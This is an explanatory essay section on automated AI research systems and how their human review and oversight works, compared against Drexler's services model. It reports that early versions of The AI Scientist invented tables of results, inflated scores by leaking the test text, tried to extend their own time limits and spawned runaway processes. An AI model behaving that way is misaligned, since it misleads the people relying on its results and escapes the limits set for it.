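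The search has four stages: getting a simple version to work, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing parts of the method to see which ones matter. The best node from each stage becomes the starting point for the next. In the runs for the peer-review trial, the system could make 21 attempts in the first stage and 12 in each of the others, each lasting at most an hour. It also repeated the best experiments with different random numbers to measure how much the results varied.

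Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) add in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, the preprint of the *Nature* paper, that the language model itself defines the measure of success, just after it comes up with the idea. In AlphaEvolve, by contrast, users have to supply the measure.

### The automated reviewer

In the last stage, a model reads the paper's text and fills in the review form used by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It does this five times, and another call to the model combines the five reviews into a decision.

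Lu and colleagues tested the 2024 reviewer, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 500 papers that people had submitted to another leading conference, ICLR. Its balanced accuracy was 65%, compared with 66% for human reviewers. The human figure comes from a 2021 experiment in which two separate NeurIPS committees judged the same papers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects, so random guessing scores about 50%.

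Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, the *Nature* paper, report results for a newer reviewer based on OpenAI's o4-mini. It scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024, some of which may have been in the model's training data, and 66% on papers from 2025, which could not have been. On the 2025 papers it therefore matched people exactly, but it made the opposite mistakes:

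- People: (48% of accepted papers + 83% of rejected papers) / 2 ≈ 66%
- Automated reviewer: (83% of accepted papers + 48% of rejected papers) / 2 ≈ 66%

The automated reviewer rarely rejects a good paper, but it accepts about half of the papers that the conference rejected, while human reviewers accept about a sixth of such papers. The comparison is inexact because the human and automated reviewers judged papers from different conferences. Accepting so many rejected papers is a problem because a system that can write hundreds of papers a week needs a reviewer mainly to filter out the bad ones.

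The reviewer was stricter with the three papers in the peer-review trial, rating them all below the standard of a main conference. When the researchers adjusted its instructions to suit a workshop, it passed one, the same paper the human reviewers favoured.

### The peer-review trial

ICLR's workshops have lower standards than its main conference. The organisers of one 2025 workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which welcomes negative results, agreed to let Sakana AI submit three AI-generated papers. The workshop received 43 submissions in all. Reviewers knew that some might be AI-generated but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers.

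The scores below come from Sakana AI's *AI Scientist ICLR2025 Workshop Experiment*, and the other figures come from the 2026 preprint. The first two papers came from the same pool of 25 ideas.

| Paper | Ideas | Experiment attempts | Drafts | Reviewers' scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25 | 8 | 24 | 6, 7, 6 | 6.33 |
| Label noise | 25 | 6 | 7 | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |
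| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | 3, 7, 4 | 4.67 |

The first paper scored above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and, according to Sakana AI, higher than 55% of the human-written papers. The researchers withdrew it before publication, as they had agreed to do with any accepted paper, because the field had no rules yet for publishing research by AI systems. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that they never held the final review, at which they could still have rejected it. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Sakana AI's researchers reviewed all three papers themselves and judged none good enough for the main conference.

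Nobody edited the papers, but people chose three of 161 ideas and three of 37 drafts. For the pest-detection paper, they also supplied real datasets and picked an idea that suited one of them. In their 2025 report, Yamada and colleagues compare this selection to a professor deciding which students' work to submit. They argue that the system would have produced the same three papers without selection, only alongside many others. That is true, but knowing which draft to submit is a large part of a researcher's skill. The trial showed that the system can produce a paper good enough for a workshop, but did not measure how often, which the researchers say was not their aim.

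### What the reviewers did not see

The successful paper tested a method for helping a neural network handle new combinations of familiar parts. The network read arithmetic expressions one symbol at a time, and the method penalised large changes between the numbers representing one symbol and the next. The method did not help, and the paper reported this as a negative result. The original idea also included tests on translation and standard datasets, and comparisons with rival methods, but the finished experiments used only short, artificial expressions.

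The researchers examined the program and found that about 57% of the test examples were also in the training data. The program had drawn both sets at random without checking for duplicates. A network can answer a repeated example from memory, so the test was a poor measure of how it handled new combinations, which was the subject of the paper.

The text also had mistakes. It credited a well-known type of network to the wrong researchers, described one graph incorrectly and drew a conclusion that another graph contradicted. Its description of the penalty was so unclear that one reviewer, who recommended acceptance, thought the penalty applied to a different part of the network. Human reviewers normally judge the text rather than the code, so a paper can pass even if its program contains a serious error.

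### Cost, and what a better model changes

Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a paper cost about $10 to $15 and each review another 25 to 50 cents. A batch of about 50 ideas took around 12 hours on eight high-end Nvidia chips. The 2025 version takes several hours per paper, and up to 15. A paper worth submitting costs more than a single draft, since people chose the successful workshop paper from 24 drafts.

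In 2024 the researchers ran the same pipeline with four different models. These are the results for one topic, diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise:

| Model | Ideas it judged new (of 51) | Ideas with successful experiments | Papers | Average score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49 | 38 | 38 | 3.82 | about $250 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 17 | 16 | 3.70 | about $300 |
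| DeepSeek Coder | 42 | 32 | 31 | 3.32 | about $10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31 | 21 | 21 | 2.30 | about $120 |

With the same pipeline, the choice of model made a large difference. Experiments succeeded for three quarters of Claude's ideas but a third of GPT-4o's. DeepSeek's papers cost about 30 cents each, though they were often missing sections. The average paper accepted at NeurIPS scores about 6, well above the average score of each of the four models.

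The *Nature* paper extends the comparison to models released up to mid-2025 and finds that newer models produce papers with higher scores. Release date accounts for about half of the variation (*R*² = 0.517), but each point on the graph averages only three or six papers. The scores come from the automated reviewer, and changing the reviewer can change them considerably. In 2024, Claude's diffusion papers averaged 3.82 and the best scored 6, which supported the claim that the system could write papers good enough for a top conference. The 2026 preprint, which applies the newer reviewer to what appear to be the same papers, reports an average of 2.97 and a maximum of 4.

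Scores also rose with more computing. The researchers kept Claude Sonnet 4 as the model writing the code and increased the number of attempts in the last two stages from 4 to 32. The search itself therefore improves scores, although this test used only six papers at each setting.

### Errors, criticism and later results

The literature check was weak from the start. Each model judged its own ideas, and Claude approved 96% of its own. The 2026 preprint acknowledges that the system can write a paper on an idea without noticing that somebody has already explored it, and that separate runs often produce very similar ideas. It also describes one success, in which the system wrote a paper on much the same idea that a human team later carried out better and published to acclaim.

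Some reported results were wrong or invented. The generated paper that Lu and colleagues chose as their main example in 2024 described a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement". It also named the wrong computer chips, since the model had no way of knowing which ones had been used. Early versions of The AI Scientist invented whole tables of results when they lacked the data. In experiments on language models, the system sometimes got impressive scores by letting the model being tested see the text it was supposed to predict.

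Outside observers have mostly questioned how much the peer-review result means. TechCrunch's *Sakana claims its AI-generated paper passed peer review* said the claim was not necessarily untrue but needed caveats. The information scientist Jevin West, quoted in Briefly's *How to build an AI Scientist*, called the system "a remarkable technological achievement" but warned that such tools could flood journals with papers of modest originality. The survey *AutoResearch AI* places both versions at level 2 on a 0-to-4 autonomy scale because people still have to check the results. It finds that systems like this are much better at searching, coding and drafting than at rejecting weak ideas or making sure results can be reproduced.

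The researchers accept most of this. They advise against taking the generated papers at face value and suggest treating them as hints for people to follow up. They also argue that many of the faults will fade as models improve, though they are less sure that better models will stop inventing facts or be able to tell a discovery from a bug.

Later results support their optimism about the models. Gusev and Bernal Neira had built their own research tools before experimenting with groups of coding agents in 2026, and the agents succeeded where those tools had not. The agents were ordinary commercial products, and some results came from a model that had been public for almost two months. The procedure was much simpler than The AI Scientist's. A fresh agent reviewed every result, and proofs or calculations served as checks where possible. Better models seem to have made much of The AI Scientist's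 elaborate pipeline unnecessary, at least in theoretical work, though human checking was still slow.

### Are prompted roles separate services?

The AI Scientist's design resembles the composition that Drexler predicted. Separate stages propose ideas, write code, inspect figures and review papers, and each passes a defined result to the next. But nobody trained a model specially for any of these jobs. In 2024 a single general model did nearly everything except the reviewing. The system in the 2026 preprint uses OpenAI's o3 for ideas and criticism of code, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for programming, GPT-4o for figures and for choosing between attempts, and o4-mini for reviews. The researchers picked the best model for each role in small trials and note that future models may combine these strengths.

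The stages count as services under Drexler's definition, which doesn't specify how a service is implemented. Each stage has a limited task, and developers can replace the model in one stage without redesigning the others.

Drexler's reasons for expecting separate services to be better and safer apply less well to The AI Scientist. A prompt does not remove abilities a stage doesn't need, so the model that reviews a paper could also write one. A prompt also does not give each stage its own training history.

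Yamada and colleagues instructed the automated reviewer to reject papers when in doubt, which made it stricter but no better at telling good papers from bad. The share of bad papers it accepted fell from 45% to 18%, but the share of good papers it rejected rose from 15% to 41%. Balanced accuracy barely changed, from 72% to 73%. Replacing o4-mini with GPT-4o, with the same instructions, lowered balanced accuracy to 54%. The margins of error are wide, at 10 to 13 percentage points, but the pattern suggests that the reviewer's skill at judging papers comes from the model and that the prompt directs how the model uses it.

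Combining several copies of the model has similar limits. With five of its reviews merged into one, the model still accepted 42% of the bad papers, compared with 45% for a single review. Averaging cancels out random mistakes, but not a leniency all five copies share.

*Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SCION, a system with separate agents for reading, generating ideas, scientific reasoning and running programs. The agents use the same underlying software but differ in their instructions, tools and access to memory. The developers separated them largely to keep the coordinating agent's working record short. Each specialist returns only a summary and keeps its failed attempts and technical logs separate. Dividing the work helps here by managing information, whereas Drexler expected the benefit to come from training each part in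 depth.

Prompted roles therefore support Drexler's prediction about how developers would organise the work, but count against his prediction about where the competence would be. Whether they also provide the safety he wanted depends on the software around them. The AI Scientist's software provided little protection. In one run, the system wrote code that kept restarting itself, and the number of running programs grew out of control. When experiments ran over their time limit, it sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The researchers now recommend running it in a sealed environment that restricts internet access, storage and the number of processes, whatever role the model is given.

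One copy of a model can also usefully check another's work if it has access to the right information. The automated reviewer sees only the finished paper, as human reviewers usually do, so it could not have found the duplicated test data in the workshop paper. A second copy of the same model with access to the program might have found it.

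## Biomedical research systems: AI co-scientist, Robin and Kosmos

The AI Scientist could run its own experiments because they were computer programs, but in medicine people have to grow the cells and later treat the patients. Drexler used medical research as a test case in section 28 of his report, in response to Nate Soares's thought experiment about a superintelligent system told to cure cancer. Nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources, filling the planet with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people to experiment on.

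Drexler replied that nobody would need to hand over the task as a whole. He listed the jobs that make up biomedical research, from developing laboratory techniques and modelling biological systems to allocating money and reviewing proposals. He expected diverse AI systems to automate and coordinate these jobs. People would oversee spending, experiments on living subjects and clinical use, where laws and institutional rules usually already require oversight.

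As with The AI Scientist, this forecast could be half right if developers divide the work but give most of it to the same general model.

### Google's AI co-scientist

Google announced its AI co-scientist in February 2025 and described it in *Nature* on 19 May 2026 under the name Co-Scientist. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) distinguishes it from Coscientist, an earlier chemistry agent by Boiko and colleagues. A researcher gives Google's system a goal in ordinary language and gets back ranked hypotheses and a research proposal. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes seven roles built on the Gemini model.

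| Role | Job |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | Breaks the goal into steps and runs the other agents, often in parallel |
| Generation | Proposes hypotheses from the literature and data |
| Proximity | Groups similar hypotheses so that the search covers varied ideas |
| Reflection | Reviews hypotheses for correctness, quality and novelty |
| Ranking | Compares hypotheses in a tournament |
| Evolution | Refines and combines the leading hypotheses |
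| Meta-review | Draws together the debates and writes the final proposal |

No program can quickly score a biological hypothesis, so the tournament does the job that an evaluator does in AlphaEvolve. The ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, partly through simulated debates, and gives each one an Elo rating, the measure that chess federations use for players. If hypotheses A and B have ratings *R*ᴀ and *R*ʙ, the standard Elo formula for the chance that A wins is

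*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ʙ − *R*ᴀ) / 400))

The winner then gains *K*(1 − *P*) points and the loser drops by the same amount, where *K* is a constant. Suppose *K* is 32 and two new hypotheses both start at 1,200. Each has an even chance of winning, so the winner rises to 1,216. If it is next compared with a hypothesis rated 1,400, its chance of winning is about 26%, and a win would add 24 points. Strong hypotheses rise after a few comparisons. The evolution agent then writes new versions of the top-ranked ones, which join the tournament.

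These ratings reflect Gemini's judgments of hypotheses that Gemini also wrote. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) lists Co-Scientist among several systems in which a language model both proposes and judges ideas. If the model tends to favor some kind of plausible but wrong argument, more rounds will not correct that. Google DeepMind uses most of the system's computing to check hypotheses against the literature and data. These checks can catch factual errors but cannot establish that an untested hypothesis is true.

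### Laboratory tests and what the model had read

Google's researchers used the system to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. They gave the 30 highest-ranked proposals to human experts, who chose five for testing. Three of the five killed leukaemia cells in the laboratory.

Three out of five is encouraging, but with a sample this small, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Many drugs can also kill cancer cells in a dish. Without results for low-ranked proposals, or for drugs that experts picked unaided, nobody can tell how much the tournament added. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* sensibly concludes from such results only that the system, with experts guiding the process, generated candidates that then worked under particular laboratory conditions.

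A second test concerned liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Experts selected three of 15 top-ranked proposals, and two significantly reduced fibrosis without poisoning other cells. Steven O'Reilly, a scientist at the biotechnology company Alcyomics, told *New Scientist* in 2025 that the drugs were already well known to act against fibrosis and that he saw nothing new in the result.

The best-known test of the co-scientist needed no new experiment, because it used a question that José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had already answered in unpublished work. They had spent years studying pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. These pieces build their own protein shells but need tails from viruses to get into a new cell. The team had found that the pieces take tails from many different viruses, which lets them enter many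 species of bacteria. The researchers asked the co-scientist how the same DNA could turn up in so many species. Within two days, it ranked the team's explanation first.

The answer was not available to the model, but much of the information needed to reach it had already been published. *New Scientist* reported that the system had access to a 2023 paper in which the same team described how the DNA takes tails from viruses. Penadés accepted that the pieces were already in print and credited the system with putting them together.

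The result is much less surprising given the 2023 paper, because the only remaining step was to realize that the tails could come from viruses of other species. A researcher might still read that paper and miss the step. The episode is good evidence that a general model can combine published findings into a correct explanation, but weak evidence of how often the model would be right when nobody knows the answer. The drug tests are better evidence of that, since the experiments came after the predictions.

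### Robin

FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, built Robin from separate agents, much as Drexler's prediction of composition suggests. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) reports that FutureHouse first released the agents individually: Crow, Falcon and Owl for searching the literature, Phoenix for designing chemical syntheses and Finch for analysing data. Robin combines Crow, Falcon and Finch.

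In the preprint *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied the system to age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. About 90% of cases are of the "dry" form, in which a layer of cells behind the retina deteriorates (*The Role of Retinal Pigment Epithelial Cells in Age-Related Macular Degeneration*). These cells normally engulf worn-out parts of the eye's light-sensing cells, a process called phagocytosis. The table shows which parts of the project Robin did and which the researchers did.

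| Step | Robin | People |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | | Named the disease |
| Strategy | Reviewed 151 papers, ranked ten disease mechanisms and proposed increasing phagocytosis | |
| First drugs | Reviewed about 400 papers, then proposed and ranked 30 candidates | Tested the top five, using fluorescent beads in place of the material Robin suggested |
| Analysis | Finch measured each drug's effect, and Robin proposed a study of gene activity | Uploaded the data, specified the analysis and checked the result |
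| Follow-up | Finch identified the genes whose activity changed | Ran the experiment and matched the raw sequences to the human genome |
| Second round | Proposed further drugs | Tested ten of them |

Robin also ranks by pairwise comparison. OpenAI's o4-mini writes the hypotheses and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet judges them, so a different company's model does the checking. This provides a little of the diversity that Drexler wanted among systems that check one another. From the judge's choices, the software estimates a strength β for each hypothesis with the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, in which the chance that hypothesis *i* beats hypothesis *j* is

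*P*(*i* beats *j*) = exp(β*ᵢ*) / (exp(β*ᵢ*) + exp(β*ⱼ*))

This is the Elo curve on a different scale, except that Robin estimates all the strengths together after the comparisons are complete. The judge compares all 45 pairs of the ten mechanisms. For the 30 drugs, it compares 300 of the 435 possible pairs, chosen at random, so each drug appears in 20 comparisons on average.

Experts compared pairs of Robin's hypotheses, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro turned their choices into a prompt for the judge. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten hypotheses were also in the experts' top ten, compared with about 3.3 expected by chance in a list of 30. Because the prompt was written to reproduce expert preferences, this agreement is not an independent test of the judge's scientific skill. When shown the same pair twice, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts.

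### Robin's drug candidate

One of the first five candidates was Y-27632, a laboratory compound that blocks an enzyme called Rho kinase. It increased phagocytosis, and the follow-up study found that it tripled the activity of *ABCA1*, a gene that helps cells pump out fats. In the second round Robin proposed ripasudil, another Rho kinase inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

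Finch calculated that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a human scientist's analysis gave 1.75-fold. The preprint reports both figures but does not explain the difference. It describes the two methods as similar, except that the human analyst also subtracted background signal, which "proved minimal". Clinical Laboratory International (2026) reports that human analysts confirmed Finch's conclusions. In the preprint, the two analyses agree on the direction of ripasudil's effect but not on its size.

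Ripasudil also appeared to work better than Y-27632, which Ghareeb and colleagues took as a sign that Robin could refine its ideas after seeing data. But they tested ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20, so the difference may partly reflect the dose. They acknowledge that a definitive comparison would require other doses and longer exposure.

Finch can produce different results from the same data and instructions because its language model is partly random. Robin can therefore launch ten independent analyses and look for agreement. In the gene study, Finch ran eight analyses and the researchers looked for genes that appeared in more than half of them. As with The AI Scientist's combined reviews, agreement does not rule out a shared mistake. Finch also depended heavily on prompts from specialists in each kind of data.

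The dispute about prior reading came up again with Robin. Its literature search had found a single paper in which Y-27632 improved phagocytosis in cells from human donors, and other researchers had already suggested Rho kinase inhibitors for different retinal diseases. FutureHouse believes nobody had proposed them for the dry form of macular degeneration. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that some people on Twitter called the idea obvious in retrospect. FutureHouse's team conceded that it was not a "move 37", the move with which DeepMind's AlphaGo surprised professional Go players in 2016.

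The team had more evidence by the time Robin appeared in *Nature* in May 2026, alongside Co-Scientist. In a later update to its announcement, FutureHouse (2025) describes a second candidate, KL001, and tests in cells taken directly from human retinas. KL001 is an experimental compound that acts on the cells' daily rhythm and had never been given to people. The team also narrowed its claim about automation. In the preprint, it said Robin could fully automate "the key intellectual steps of the scientific process". *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery*, the *Nature* version, claims to automate only hypothesis generation and data analysis, which fits the division of labour in the table much better.

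Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) notes that both *Nature* papers present only biological data and mostly simple hypotheses, such as that a certain drug will work for a certain disease. Such hypotheses suit a system that reads widely, because the evidence for a new use of an old drug is often scattered across papers that no one person has read together. Ghareeb and colleagues list cases in which researchers took a decade or more to connect the evidence.

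A design change in Robin bears on Ngo's worry about the service that coordinates the others. Robin originally had an agent that chose which tool to call next. Ghareeb and colleagues noticed that it almost always called the tools in the same order, so they replaced it with a fixed script. The models still read, proposed and judged, while ordinary software passed the results along. For this task, coordination did not require a model with a broad understanding of the world or long-term planning.

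### Kosmos

Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse, designed Kosmos for investigations where a fixed script is less useful because each finding changes what to look at next. Mitchener and colleagues describe the system in *Kosmos* (2025). A researcher supplies a dataset and an open-ended objective, and Kosmos works for up to 12 hours, repeatedly analysing the data, searching the literature and forming hypotheses. In an average run, it reads about 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code.

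That is far more text than a model can take into account at once. Kosmos therefore keeps a structured record, which Mitchener and colleagues call a world model, of what its agents have found. Each data-analysis or literature agent gets a limited question and reports its findings to the record, which the system uses to set the next questions. About 200 such agent runs can contribute to one investigation. The investigation as a whole is also limited, even though its objective may be open-ended.

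Independent scientists checked statements from Kosmos's reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. Accuracy was about 86% for statements based on data analysis and 82% for those based on the literature, but only 58% for statements that combined evidence into an interpretation. This is a serious weakness, because the interpretation is usually what a researcher wants from the report. Errors also compound when a conclusion rests on several statements. If five statements are each 79.4% likely to be accurate, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are accurate is only about 32%. Kosmos links every statement to code or a paper, which makes errors easier to trace, but someone still has to check those sources.

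The researchers who tried Kosmos estimated that a long run did as much work as they would have done in six months. This estimate is subjective and leaves out the time needed to find the inaccurate fifth of the statements. Three of the seven discoveries that Mitchener and colleagues highlight reproduced findings from manuscripts that Kosmos had not read during its run. As in Penadés's case, these discoveries can be compared with a human result, so they test whether the system can reach a known answer.

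### AlphaFold and other specialist models

General models supply most of the scientific judgement in Co-Scientist and Robin. The specialist models that Drexler expected to do the work are now used mainly as tools. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence, and GNoME makes predictions about inorganic crystals. Zheng and colleagues observe that most laboratories still use such models in isolation, with a scientist preparing the input, running the model, inspecting the output and carrying it to the next program.

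Research agents can take over this carrying. Co-Scientist can look up proteins in the UniProt database and drug-like molecules in ChEMBL. Google DeepMind has also connected it to AlphaFold, but was still testing this connection with selected partners in May 2026. Biomni, one of the agents covered in AACR's *Eye on AI* (2026), gives a general model access to a large collection of biomedical software and databases. Robin did not use a specialist model like AlphaFold. Its Finch agent wrote code that used standard statistical packages.

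The Virtual Lab, which Swanson and colleagues built in 2024, shows the division of labour in detail. Its task was to design nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, that would bind to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. OpenAI's GPT-4o played a principal investigator, several scientists and a critic, who discussed the problem in a series of meetings. They decided to modify four known nanobodies and chose three specialist programs for the job:

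1. ESM, a model trained on protein sequences, scored possible mutations by how plausible the resulting protein looked.
2. AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold for groups of proteins, predicted how each promising mutant would fit against the virus's spike protein.
3. Rosetta, a program based on physics, estimated how tightly the two would bind.

GPT-4o wrote code to run these programs and combine their scores, and the best mutants went through further rounds of mutation. This produced 92 designs, which people made and tested. Two bound better to a recent variant while still binding strongly to the original virus.

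GPT-4o chose the tasks and tools, while the specialist programs made the predictions about particular molecules. Drexler had expected this same relationship between a theoretical physics system and a mathematical system it could call on. AlphaFold also closely fits his definition of a service, because it takes a sequence, returns a structure and stops, and does not determine what the structure is used for.

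AlphaTensor, the specialist that AlphaEvolve overtook, had no such lasting role, perhaps partly because a general model could write a short program for multiplying matrices and find out almost immediately whether it worked. AlphaFold's ability comes from training on a huge store of experimentally determined protein structures. An agent cannot recreate that ability by writing a few hundred lines of code, and calling the finished model is much easier. If this explanation is right, specialists last longest where their knowledge comes from large bodies of non-verbal data and where wrong answers are slow to detect.

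The test of section 28 therefore gives a mixed result. Developers split biomedical research into searching, proposing, criticising and analysing, as Drexler expected. But he expected diverse systems to do these tasks, and in Co-Scientist one model does almost all of them. Robin uses two general models, and either could probably do the other's tasks. The diversity is mainly among the tools. This favours Ngo's view for reading and reasoning, and Drexler's for predicting how molecules behave.

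### The work left to people

Drexler expected people to guide and monitor research from outside the loop, but in biomedicine they still worked inside it. Robin's users ran every experiment and changed the test when the material it specified was not readily available. Robin gave them only an outline of each experiment, so they had to work out the detailed procedure.

Laboratory work limits how much a faster model can help. Before each of Robin's phagocytosis tests, the cells had to grow until they covered the dish and then mature for another seven days. A laboratory can prepare several batches in parallel, but a better model will not shorten that week. By Amdahl's law, if laboratory work takes 90% of a project's time, a system that did all the rest instantly would make the project only about 11% faster.

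People also kept the important choices. They picked five leukaemia drugs from Co-Scientist's list of 30, and Robin's cycle continues until a person is satisfied with a candidate. Drexler had argued that a system able to make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options, so people would have little reason to give up the final choice when they had time to consider it. Drug researchers have that time. According to Nature Asia (2026), both teams say that a scientist would always be in the loop, and Robin's candidates still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

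Some of the oversight is automated, as Drexler suggested it could be. After independent evaluations of whether Co-Scientist could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Google DeepMind added classifiers that flag unethical research goals and limit dangerous information. The classifiers check the system's inputs and outputs, so they do not require an understanding of how Gemini works internally, but they can only stop what they detect.

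Checking ordinary results is harder to automate. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. 46% of those who saved time by using AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Gusev and Bernal Neira's own coding agents did well in theoretical work, but in a field that needed laboratory work, the agents could only propose experiments that nobody had yet run.

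Both *Nature* papers anticipate closer links with automated laboratories, where robots would carry out the experiments. People would then do much less of the practical work that now keeps them involved, and their role would be closer to the guidance and monitoring Drexler described. Automation would also remove a built-in check, because a scientist now has to read a proposal closely enough to carry it out.

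## Mathematics: from specialist provers to general models

Mathematical research needs no laboratory, and a computer can check every step of a formally written proof. Specialist and general systems have also attempted the same competition, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a year apart. Mathematics is therefore a more direct test than biology of whether competence comes from specialist models, as Drexler expected, or from one general system, as Ngo expected.

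### Proofs that a computer can check

Many of these systems write their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In Lean, a proof is a piece of data. A proof of "*P* and *Q*", for example, is a pair containing a proof of *P* and a proof of *Q*. To prove that "*P* and *Q*" implies "*Q* and *P*", a user can write a function that takes such a pair and returns it in the opposite order. A program called the kernel checks that each piece is of the right kind and accepts or rejects the whole proof.

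Lean users mostly build proofs from tactics, commands that each do part of the proof and leave a simpler goal. They can also use Mathlib, a community library of definitions and theorems. Translating ordinary mathematics into Lean, known as formalisation, takes people a long time because they must include even steps that human readers would consider too obvious to write down.

### AlphaGeometry

Solving a geometry problem often requires adding a point or line that the question doesn't mention. Finding a useful one is usually the hard part, because there are infinitely many to choose from. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which uses a language model to suggest these additions. A conventional program, the symbolic engine, deduces new facts by applying rules of geometry and algebra until it can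 find no more.

Suppose a triangle has equal sides *AB* and *AC*, and the task is to prove that the angles at *B* and *C* are equal. If the engine can't find a proof, the language model might add *D*, the midpoint of *BC*. Triangles *ABD* and *ACD* then have three matching sides, so the engine can deduce that the angles at *B* and *C* are equal. Harder problems take several rounds of this.

There were few human proofs in a suitable format, so the researchers made their own training data. They generated nearly a billion random sets of starting conditions, ran the engine on them and traced each conclusion back to the conditions it depended on. If a proof used a point that did not appear in the conclusion, that point became an example of a useful addition. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which contained such additions. The researchers trained the language model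 only on this data.

Trinh and colleagues then tested several systems on 30 problems from past Olympiads.

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with GPT-4 suggesting additions | 15 |
| Engine with rules of thumb written by people | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The last four systems use the same engine, so the comparison between them is unusually clean. Adding the specialist language model solved eleven more problems, while adding GPT-4 solved one more. AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems with less than 2% of its usual search budget, so its advantage did not come only from a longer search. At the start of 2024, Drexler's argument for training each part in depth was right about geometry. But AlphaGeometry handled only geometry, and its notation could not express about a quarter of the Olympiad's geometry problems.

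### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind built for other branches of mathematics, works in Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter network, which reads the current state of a proof, suggests tactics and estimates how much work is left. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean and continues from the most promising results. DeepMind's earlier AlphaZero searched through moves in chess and Go in much the same way.

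Each tactic costs one point. If a goal splits into parts that all need proving, only the longest part counts towards the score:

*G* = −max(*T*₁, *T*₂, …)

Here *T*ᵢ is the number of tactics on the longest path through part *i*. Splitting an eight-step proof into parts of two and six steps scores −6, while splitting it into two parts of four scores −4. The scoring therefore rewards the network for dividing a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

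AlphaProof's network first learned from code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 steps in human proofs from Mathlib. After that it learned mainly from its own attempts at proofs. This stage needed far more problems than people had formalised, so a version of Gemini trained for the task translated about a million problems written in ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements. Mistranslations did little harm, because AlphaProof could learn from proving or disproving whatever statement it received.

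When AlphaProof works on the hardest problems, it keeps training on variations of them, such as simpler or more general versions, until it can solve the originals. Like the search system TTT-Discover, it therefore departs from Drexler's separation of development from product. The risk is small here because Lean checks the proof regardless of how the network has changed.

### Two Olympiads

Google DeepMind combined several systems to attempt the 2024 Olympiad problems, which experts first translated by hand. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested hundreds of possible answers. AlphaProof disproved most of the wrong ones and then tried to prove the rest. It solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five human contestants solved, and spent two to three days on each. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving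 International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving its translation. The combined score was 28 out of 42, one point below a gold medal.

This arrangement is close to what Drexler described, with different systems doing well-defined parts of a larger task. A year later, a single general model did better without dividing the work this way. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. It read the official questions and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours. An OpenAI model also reached gold-medal standard. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that neither model used tools or the internet.

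The two years are not a controlled comparison, because the problems were different, the general models were newer, and Google gave Gemini a curated collection of good solutions and some advice on Olympiad problems. Even so, the change was fast. The AlphaProof paper, published in November 2025, still described the Olympiad as out of reach for current language models, four months after Google's own model had won gold.

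The general models' proofs had one disadvantage. People had to read and mark them, whereas Lean had already checked AlphaProof's.

### Provers built for Lean

Specialist systems also improved. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, proved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad in Lean, according to the developer pavankumart18. The general models that year were therefore more convenient and had a wider range, but did not score higher. In December 2025, the company Axiom Math tried AxiomProver, its group of Lean agents, on the Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates. Axiom reports that AxiomProver solved eight of the 12 problems by the end of the competition and the other four over the following days.

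*Ax-Prover* (2025) gives reasons why developers might still prefer a general model. It argues that specialist provers have trouble keeping up with changes to Mathlib, such as the renaming of a theorem about square roots in March 2025, and that training them for Lean makes them lose the ability to use other tools and work with people. Specialist provers also need powerful computers and expert operators. A general model such as Claude or GPT has knowledge of physics and computer science as well as mathematics.

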